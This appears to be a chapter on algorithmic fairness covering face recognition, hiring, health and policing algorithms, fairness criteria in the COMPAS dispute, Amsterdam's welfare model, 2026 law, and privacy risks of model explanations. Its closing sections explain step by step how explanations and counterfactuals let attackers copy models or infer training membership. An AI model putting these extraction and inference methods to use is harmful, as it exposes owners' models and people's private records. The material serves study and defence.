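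The two kinds of error have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at a bad angle. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, possibly because the training data contained too few people from a group. The 2019 results support this explanation. American algorithms produced more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones, but Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* notes that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. Developers in Asia probably had more pictures of Asian faces, though the test did not examine training data.

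The gap matters most when police search for a face in a large collection. Suppose they search photographs of 10,000 young men from the same country as the man in the search picture, and he is not among them. If the software makes 10,000 separate comparisons at the rates above, it will report an average of 0.4 false matches for Poland and 6.5 for Ghana. Police can raise the threshold to reduce both numbers, but they will then miss more true matches.

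A false match does not have to lead to an arrest, because an officer can check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the false match, but police could also have prevented the arrest by looking at the footage.

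### Learning from past decisions

A model can have plenty of data about a group and still treat it unfairly if the labels record what prejudiced people decided. Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment is the standard example. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to rate candidates from one to five stars. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

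A shortage of women among the applicants would not necessarily have this effect. The toy spam filter gave each word a weight based on how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and a similar filter could compare the CVs of people a company hired with those of people it rejected. If "women's" appears in 2% of each group's CVs, its weight is ln(0.02/0.02) = 0, however few women applied. If it appears in 1% of the successful CVs and 2% of the rejected ones, its weight is ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The filter then penalises the word because recruiters were less likely to choose people who used it. Dastin's sources did not explain exactly what Amazon's models counted as success, so we can't tell whether the models learned from biased hiring or just favoured CVs that resembled the majority's.

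Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

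### When cost stands in for illness

Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Databases don't record how much help a patient needs, so developers predict something they do record, such as how much each patient's care will cost next year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial product of this kind. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, as well as what later happened to the patients. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%.

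At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

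The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict cost, which it did well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, time off work and lower trust in doctors, and to how doctors treat Black patients. Because Black patients receive less care at the same level of illness, an accurate forecast of their costs underestimates how ill they are.

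The researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label.

| What the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

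Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models' ability to find expensive or sick patients changed much less. The increase was larger in the simulation because it used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, and this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could enrol patients below the automatic cut-off, but they had corrected far less of the bias. Their choices raised the share of Black patients from the 18.3% expected from the scores alone to only 19.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

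### Why deleting race or sex doesn't help

The health algorithm did not use race as an input, but leaving it out made no difference to the discrimination because the cost data already reflected race. Other inputs can also stand in for race.

Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, although both groups repaid equally well. The bank trains a model on these decisions and removes the applicant's group from the inputs, which leaves only the district where the applicant lives.

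| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Approved in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 74% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 56% |

The model learns to give northerners a score of 0.74 and southerners 0.56. If the bank approves every score above 0.6, it accepts everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and therefore 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups was 30 percentage points when people made the decisions and is 60 with the model, even though the model was never given anyone's group.

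Putting the group back into the model's inputs would not help either, because the fault is in the labels. The model would give group A a score of 0.8 and group B a score of 0.5, and the bank would approve everyone in A and no one in B. A real application form has dozens of entries, and several entries that each reveal little about a person's group may together reveal it almost exactly. Amazon's engineers could delete the word "women's", but the CVs still contained thousands of other words that men and women use at different rates.

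Adding inputs to a model can increase the harm caused by a poor label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem in models that predict arrests as a substitute for crime. Because police patrol some areas more than others, a person's address can strongly affect their chance of arrest even if it is only weakly related to whether they commit crimes. Including the address may therefore improve a model's predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime worse.

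### Patrols that create their own evidence

Bias in a record can also grow through a *feedback loop*, in which a model's decisions shape the data on which it is later trained or judged. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. If a single patrol goes each day to the district with the higher count, finds one incident and logs it, that district's count keeps rising while the other's stays at 10.

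| Day | First district | Second district | First district's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |

After 100 days, the first district appears to have 11 times as much crime as the second. Every entry in the record is true, but nobody has looked for crime in the second district, so more data collected the same way makes the error larger instead of correcting it.

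In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested whether this could happen with real software. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, had published its algorithm, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, to select areas to patrol for every day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's.

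The survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm sent patrols to places that already had too many arrests relative to drug use. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then added feedback to the simulation by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to its data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

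According to The Markup (2021), PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its algorithm can't violate civil rights because it does not use race data. The two-district bank example shows that this does not follow. A stronger objection is that the study was a simulation using the published algorithm rather than forecasts that any police department had acted on, and that the 20% was an assumption.

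#### Sending patrols by lottery

A less extreme policy is to send patrols to each district in proportion to its recorded incidents, so that a district with 52% of them has a 52% chance of being patrolled each day. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this policy as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour stands for the district. Every day the police draw a ball, visit that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

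If crime is equal in both districts, neither district comes to dominate the record, but the record doesn't reliably approach an equal split either. The first district's share settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers. If those are 11 and 10, the final share averages 52%, and 42% or 63% would not be unusual.

If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the whole police force eventually ends up in one of them. Ensign and colleagues proved that with a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100%. The shift is very slow. In this model, the second district's crime record grows roughly as the first's raised to the power 1.1, so if the two start level, the first has to grow about ten-billion-fold before the second is ten times as large, and no police force will ever record that many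 crimes. The feedback loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old incidents, as PredPol's does. In a simulation with Oakland data and 1% of the record discarded each day, an area that should have received 56.7% of the patrols ended up with all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report crimes wherever police are patrolling. Suppose one district has twice as much crime as the other, and reported crimes count as much as those police discover. The quieter district should get 33% of the patrols, but it gets 27% under Ensign and colleagues' formula. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the error is only about one percentage point. The danger is therefore greatest for crimes such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and smaller for burglary, which victims usually report.

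#### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before they reach the software, with a larger share discarded from districts that police visit more often. If 90 of 100 patrols go to the first district and 10 to the second, and each finds one crime, the raw record is 90 to 10. Discarding 90% of the first district's incidents and 10% of the second's leaves 9 in each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. In simulations, this brought the distribution of patrols close to that of actual crime, though results with PredPol's algorithm varied considerably from run to run.

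The correction works only if police visit every district at least sometimes and find crime in proportion to how much occurs. It can't repair the 111-to-10 record, because police never visited the second district. If officers record twice as large a share of the crimes in one district because they search more people there, the corrected record will still exaggerate that district's crime twofold relative to the other's.

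We can't tell from police data whether that is happening, because the data only show where police recorded crime. That depends on where officers went, what they looked for and whether residents trusted them enough to call. National surveys include crimes people never reported, but they are rarely detailed enough to check a single neighbourhood. Lum and Isaac therefore had to estimate Oakland's drug use from national figures, so their comparison depends on how well those figures fit the city.

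### Prejudice that depends on how the question is asked

Language models learn from text that expresses many kinds of prejudice. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 example in which a program that had learned word associations completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Developers have since trained models to avoid such answers, but prejudice can persist in less obvious forms.

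Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The texts never mentioned race. The models, which included GPT-4, linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of these speakers and 22.8% of the others. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models' descriptions were mostly favourable, so a test made up only of direct questions would have missed the problem.

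Audits from 2025 found bias in favour of some groups and against others. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with the same qualifications, but Black men scored lower than otherwise identical candidates. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

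Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a finding of no bias can depend on the test. Earlier audits had found little difference between groups when a simple prompt told models not to discriminate. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

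Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient (*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*). The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and mental health assessments for some groups of LGBT patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. Extra care does not always help the patient, and an audit that looked only for refusals would have missed these differences.

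Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Studies will probably keep disagreeing about the direction of the bias, because the results depend on the task and the wording of the prompt. A model that favoured women in one published test may not favour them when an employer uses it with its own job advertisements.

#### How human ratings can add bias

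After initial training, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer the first:

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but 60% of raters prefer the one that assumes an engineer is a man. The difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The standard version of this training multiplies the odds of giving the preferred answer instead of the other by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave both answers equally often and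 β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model assumes the engineer is a man about 98% of the time.

The raters, like the training data, may also be unrepresentative of the people who will use the model. And they can only mark down what they notice. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback had reduced open racial stereotypes but not the prejudice against dialect. A rater can spot a slur in a single answer, but would have to compare the model's answers to different dialects to notice that it suggests worse jobs to people who write in one of them.

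## Can discrimination be measured and removed?

Discrimination is rarely visible in a single decision, so measuring it requires comparing a model's decisions about different groups. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and the same model can pass one comparison and fail another.

### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a court uses a model that gives each defendant a score, S, and labels everyone above a cut-off "high risk". Let D = 1 if a defendant gets that label, and Y = 1 if they later reoffend. P(D = 1 | a) is the share of group a that gets the label, and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, a) is the same share among members of group a who don't reoffend.

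- *Equal selection rates:* the same share of each group gets the label, so P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b).
- *Equal error rates:* people who don't reoffend are equally likely to get the label in both groups, so P(D = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, b). This share is the *false-positive rate*. The *false-negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom the model labels low risk, must also match.
- *Equal meaning:* the same result implies the same risk in both groups. *Calibration* requires this of every score s, so P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b). *Predictive parity* requires it only of the high-risk label, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, b). This last probability is the label's *precision*.

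### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years. The percentages below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

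| Share of defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get the higher-risk label. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked all ten scores and found that COMPAS was close to calibrated.

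A reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the precision figures in the last row are unreliable. It hardly affected the error rates.

The data also record new charges rather than new crimes, so if police arrest Black defendants more readily, even a perfectly calibrated score can exaggerate how often they offend.

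### Why both sides could be right

The two groups had different *base rates*, or shares of people who reoffended. Suppose a model's high-risk label has a precision of 0.6 in two groups of 1,200 people, and the model misses 30% of reoffenders in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 420 | 252 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (420 and 252 are 60% of these) | 700 | 420 |
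| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 280 | 168 |
| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Chouldechova gives the general formula, where p is the base rate, PPV the precision, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a model has the same precision, below 1, for two groups with different base rates, at least one of its error rates must differ between them. The court could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 20% while keeping the same precision, but the model would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. Or it could set the false-positive rate to 20% and the false-negative rate to 30% in both groups, but precision would then be 78% in the first group and 60% in the second.

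Calibration doesn't always imply predictive parity, although Chouldechova's paper treats it as if it does. Suppose the high-risk label covers people with a 60% risk and people with a 90% risk. If the people labelled high-risk in group a are split equally between the two, the label's precision in that group is 75%. If five-sixths of those in group b have a 60% risk, its precision there is 65%, although a given score means the same risk in both groups. A calibrated score could therefore have equal error rates at one cut-off.

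Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. The result does not depend on a cut-off score.

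The reason takes a few lines. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation allows only one value of p, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). For example, if reoffenders average 0.7 in both groups, people who don't reoffend must average 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to estimates made by judges as well as those made by computers.

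### Which criterion should decide?

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. Chouldechova argues that some uses justify balancing the error rates, because those rates determine who bears the punishment. If a higher-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, then by ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants who would not. Among those who do reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more. If the label brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

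The main argument for calibration is that judges must be able to trust a score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

Of the three criteria, equal selection rates are the hardest to defend when the groups really do differ in what the model predicts, and a model could meet this one by choosing people at random. But it is the only one that doesn't depend on recorded outcomes. Calibration and equal error rates are both measured against those records, so they are only as reliable as the arrests or past decisions in them. An organisation that doubts its records has a good reason to look at selection rates as well.

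### What a correction costs

A developer can equalize a finished model's error rates across groups by changing some of its labels. In ProPublica's data, for example, one could randomly change 14.5% of Black defendants' higher-risk labels to low risk and 19.4% of white defendants' low-risk labels to higher risk. Both groups would then have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 38%, but overall accuracy would fall from 65.1% to 61.6%. About 117 fewer Black defendants would be wrongly labeled higher risk, but 221 more white defendants would be, and the label's precision for white defendants would drop to 51%.

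A developer who has the underlying scores could set a separate cut-off for each group and would probably lose less accuracy. But this treats people differently because of their race, and US law has banned such cut-offs in employment tests since 1991.

Another method adds a penalty to the loss during training:

total = average loss + λ × gap between the groups

The bank in the earlier example, with 950 majority and 50 minority borrowers, could choose rule A, which was right about 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority, or rule B, which was right about 80% and 95%. If the loss is the overall error rate, any λ above 0.625 makes B the better choice. The bank would then make about 17 fewer mistakes about minority borrowers and 142 more about majority borrowers. A more flexible model might reduce mistakes about minority borrowers while adding fewer about majority borrowers.

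Corrections before training change the data. In the health-care example, the developers replaced a misleading label, but often no better label exists. *Reweighting* keeps the labels and changes how much each record counts. In the bank example, officers approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, with equally many applicants in each. To make both rates 65%, the bank multiplies the weight of group A's approvals by 0.65/0.8 ≈ 0.81 and of its refusals by 0.35/0.2 = 1.75. For group B, the weights are 1.3 and 0.7. In the weighted data, group membership no longer predicts approval. Amsterdam used reweighting on a real system, and the results show the drawbacks it can have.

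### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam took unusual care, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Its design let people see how each fact affected the score. The city consulted data protection officials and the firm Deloitte, ran bias tests and entered the model in a public register. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who got some variables removed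 but still wanted the project stopped. They objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The first version failed its bias test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
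| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, the same pattern as in COMPAS. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. But the records came from past investigations, so part of that difference may reflect caseworkers' prejudice.

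The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap in that measure, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the last measure grew substantially. So did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

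In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than caseworkers'. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A low cut-off would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias. Some of that bias may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

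The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when nobody intervenes in time. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its model before using it, limited the pilot and stopped it within months. The council of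 welfare recipients would still object that the pilot involved real people who had not agreed to take part.

### Are biased people easier to correct?

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers. Its own tests had shown that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

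Their argument is somewhat persuasive. An auditor can run a model on the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, whereas a caseworker given both versions would remember the first. A city can also retrain one model more easily than hundreds of employees. Chouldechova adds that a large body of research has found statistical risk tools more accurate than professionals' judgement, and she warns against abandoning these tools because of bad headlines.

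Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, replied that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. He said such biases would be hard to detect, and he questioned whether a city should use past data to predict how its citizens will behave. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

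Amsterdam's experience supports the claim that models are easier to audit, but gives less support to the claim that they are easier to correct. The city could measure its model's bias precisely, but its correction did not hold up in use. A model's owner also has to want an audit. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. An unaudited model can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles, unlike caseworkers, whose prejudices vary.

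### What the law requires in late 2026

US law distinguishes between treating someone worse because of a trait such as race and *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more without sufficient justification. Disparate impact matters most for algorithms because a claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The claimant usually starts by showing a difference in selection rates, and the defendant can then try to justify the rule.

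The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley accuses Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, of discrimination by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that the company could be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. A software company may therefore be liable as well as the employer.

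In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue together. Workday argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. The judge disagreed and in July 2026 refused to allow an early appeal, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up that group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It also points out that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case doesn't include it. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

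The federal government has abandoned disparate impact as a test for discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from Regulation B in July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that in nearly 50 years the bureau had never taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the new reading. The change doesn't bind the states, and Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as still recognising disparate impact in lending.

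The states are moving in different directions on AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops that duty and mandatory impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure. Since 1 October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

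The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't specify which fairness criterion a system must meet. The July amendment delays these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into other products.

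Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A developer without data on applicants' ethnicity can't check any of the three criteria for ethnic groups.

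## Does fixing one of these problems make another worse?

Not recording applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but makes it harder to check for bias. Several other fixes also conflict, and researchers have measured some of these conflicts.

### Explanations help people copy a model

An explanation reveals more about the function a model computes, which helps anyone who wants to copy it. Copying the three-parameter loan model took three queries when the API returned only probabilities. If the API also returned the slope of the probability with respect to each entry, one query would be enough, even for a form with 1,000 entries. For the refused applicant with an income of $10,000 and a debt of $40,000, p is 0.182 and the slopes are 0.298 and −0.149. In this kind of model, each slope is the weight times p × (1 − p), which is 0.149 here. Dividing the slopes by 0.149 gives the weights, 2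 and −1, and the probability then gives the offset.

A neural network is harder to copy because its slopes vary across inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) presents an efficient method for networks with one hidden layer. For example, a unit might double its input, replace a negative result with zero, and add three times the result to the score. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 6 for positive ones, so the jump in slope at zero reveals the unit's whole effect. The attacker moves along a line through the input space, finds each jump by repeatedly halving an interval, and learns about one unit from each. For a network with h units, this takes roughly h × log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs, provided no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others'.

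In experiments, revealing a model's slopes (how much its output changes with each input pixel) cut the number of queries needed to copy a one-layer digit classifier by a factor of 1,000. Copying a small network for the same digits to 95% accuracy took 10 queries instead of 1,000. For two larger image networks, the reduction was only tenfold. Averaging the slopes over noisy copies of a picture, which makes saliency maps look cleaner, gave practically no protection against copying.

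A bank is more likely to offer counterfactuals than slopes. The refused applicant would have got the loan with $7,500 more income or $15,000 less debt. Either change would put the applicant exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, which is a straight line, so the two points determine it. Anyone who knows the type of model and the applicant's entries can therefore work out from one letter who gets approved.

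In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to copy small networks trained on census incomes, COMPAS records and Taiwanese credit card data. With 250 queries, each answered with one counterfactual, the copies agreed with the originals on about 92%, 90% and 98% of test cases. An ordinary attack on the income model used 8,059 queries and reached 81% agreement. But that copy was correct for 76% of people, the same score a model would get by predicting the lower income for everyone. The ordinary attack probably failed outright, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals.

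Detecting such copying is difficult because 250 queries look like normal use, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Offering one counterfactual instead of several reveals less about the model but leaves applicants fewer options. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK* (2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, cites a generator of deliberately noisy counterfactuals that made copying nearly as hard as it is without explanations. A bank can also limit explanations to real refusals, so that nobody can request them for thousands of invented applicants.

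### What explanations reveal about people

In a *membership inference* attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If a clinic trained the model on its addiction patients' records, a successful attacker learns whether that person was one of those patients.

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and the slopes are small when confidence is high. In the loan model, the slopes are 0.02 and −0.01 when p is 0.99, but 0.48 and −0.24 when p is 0.6. An attacker can therefore guess that a record with small slopes was in the training data.

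Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tried this attack on six datasets. It worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, where the models had partly memorised their training data. The hospital model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on two datasets with few features, where the models had memorised little, and it also failed on photographs. When the attacker could already see the model's loss on a record, the explanation did not detectably improve the attack.

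Explanations that quote the most influential training records are much riskier, because they disclose those records outright. Unusual records tend to have the most influence, so these explanations are especially likely to expose minorities' data.

LIME isn't safe in general, even though it revealed nothing in these tests. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack that used LIME, SHAP and similar methods to choose which parts of a picture to alter, then tracked how the model's confidence fell. It identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. Part of its success came from the way it queried the model, since a version without explanations also beat older attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% by limiting, masking or adding noise to explanations, which lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness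 on average.

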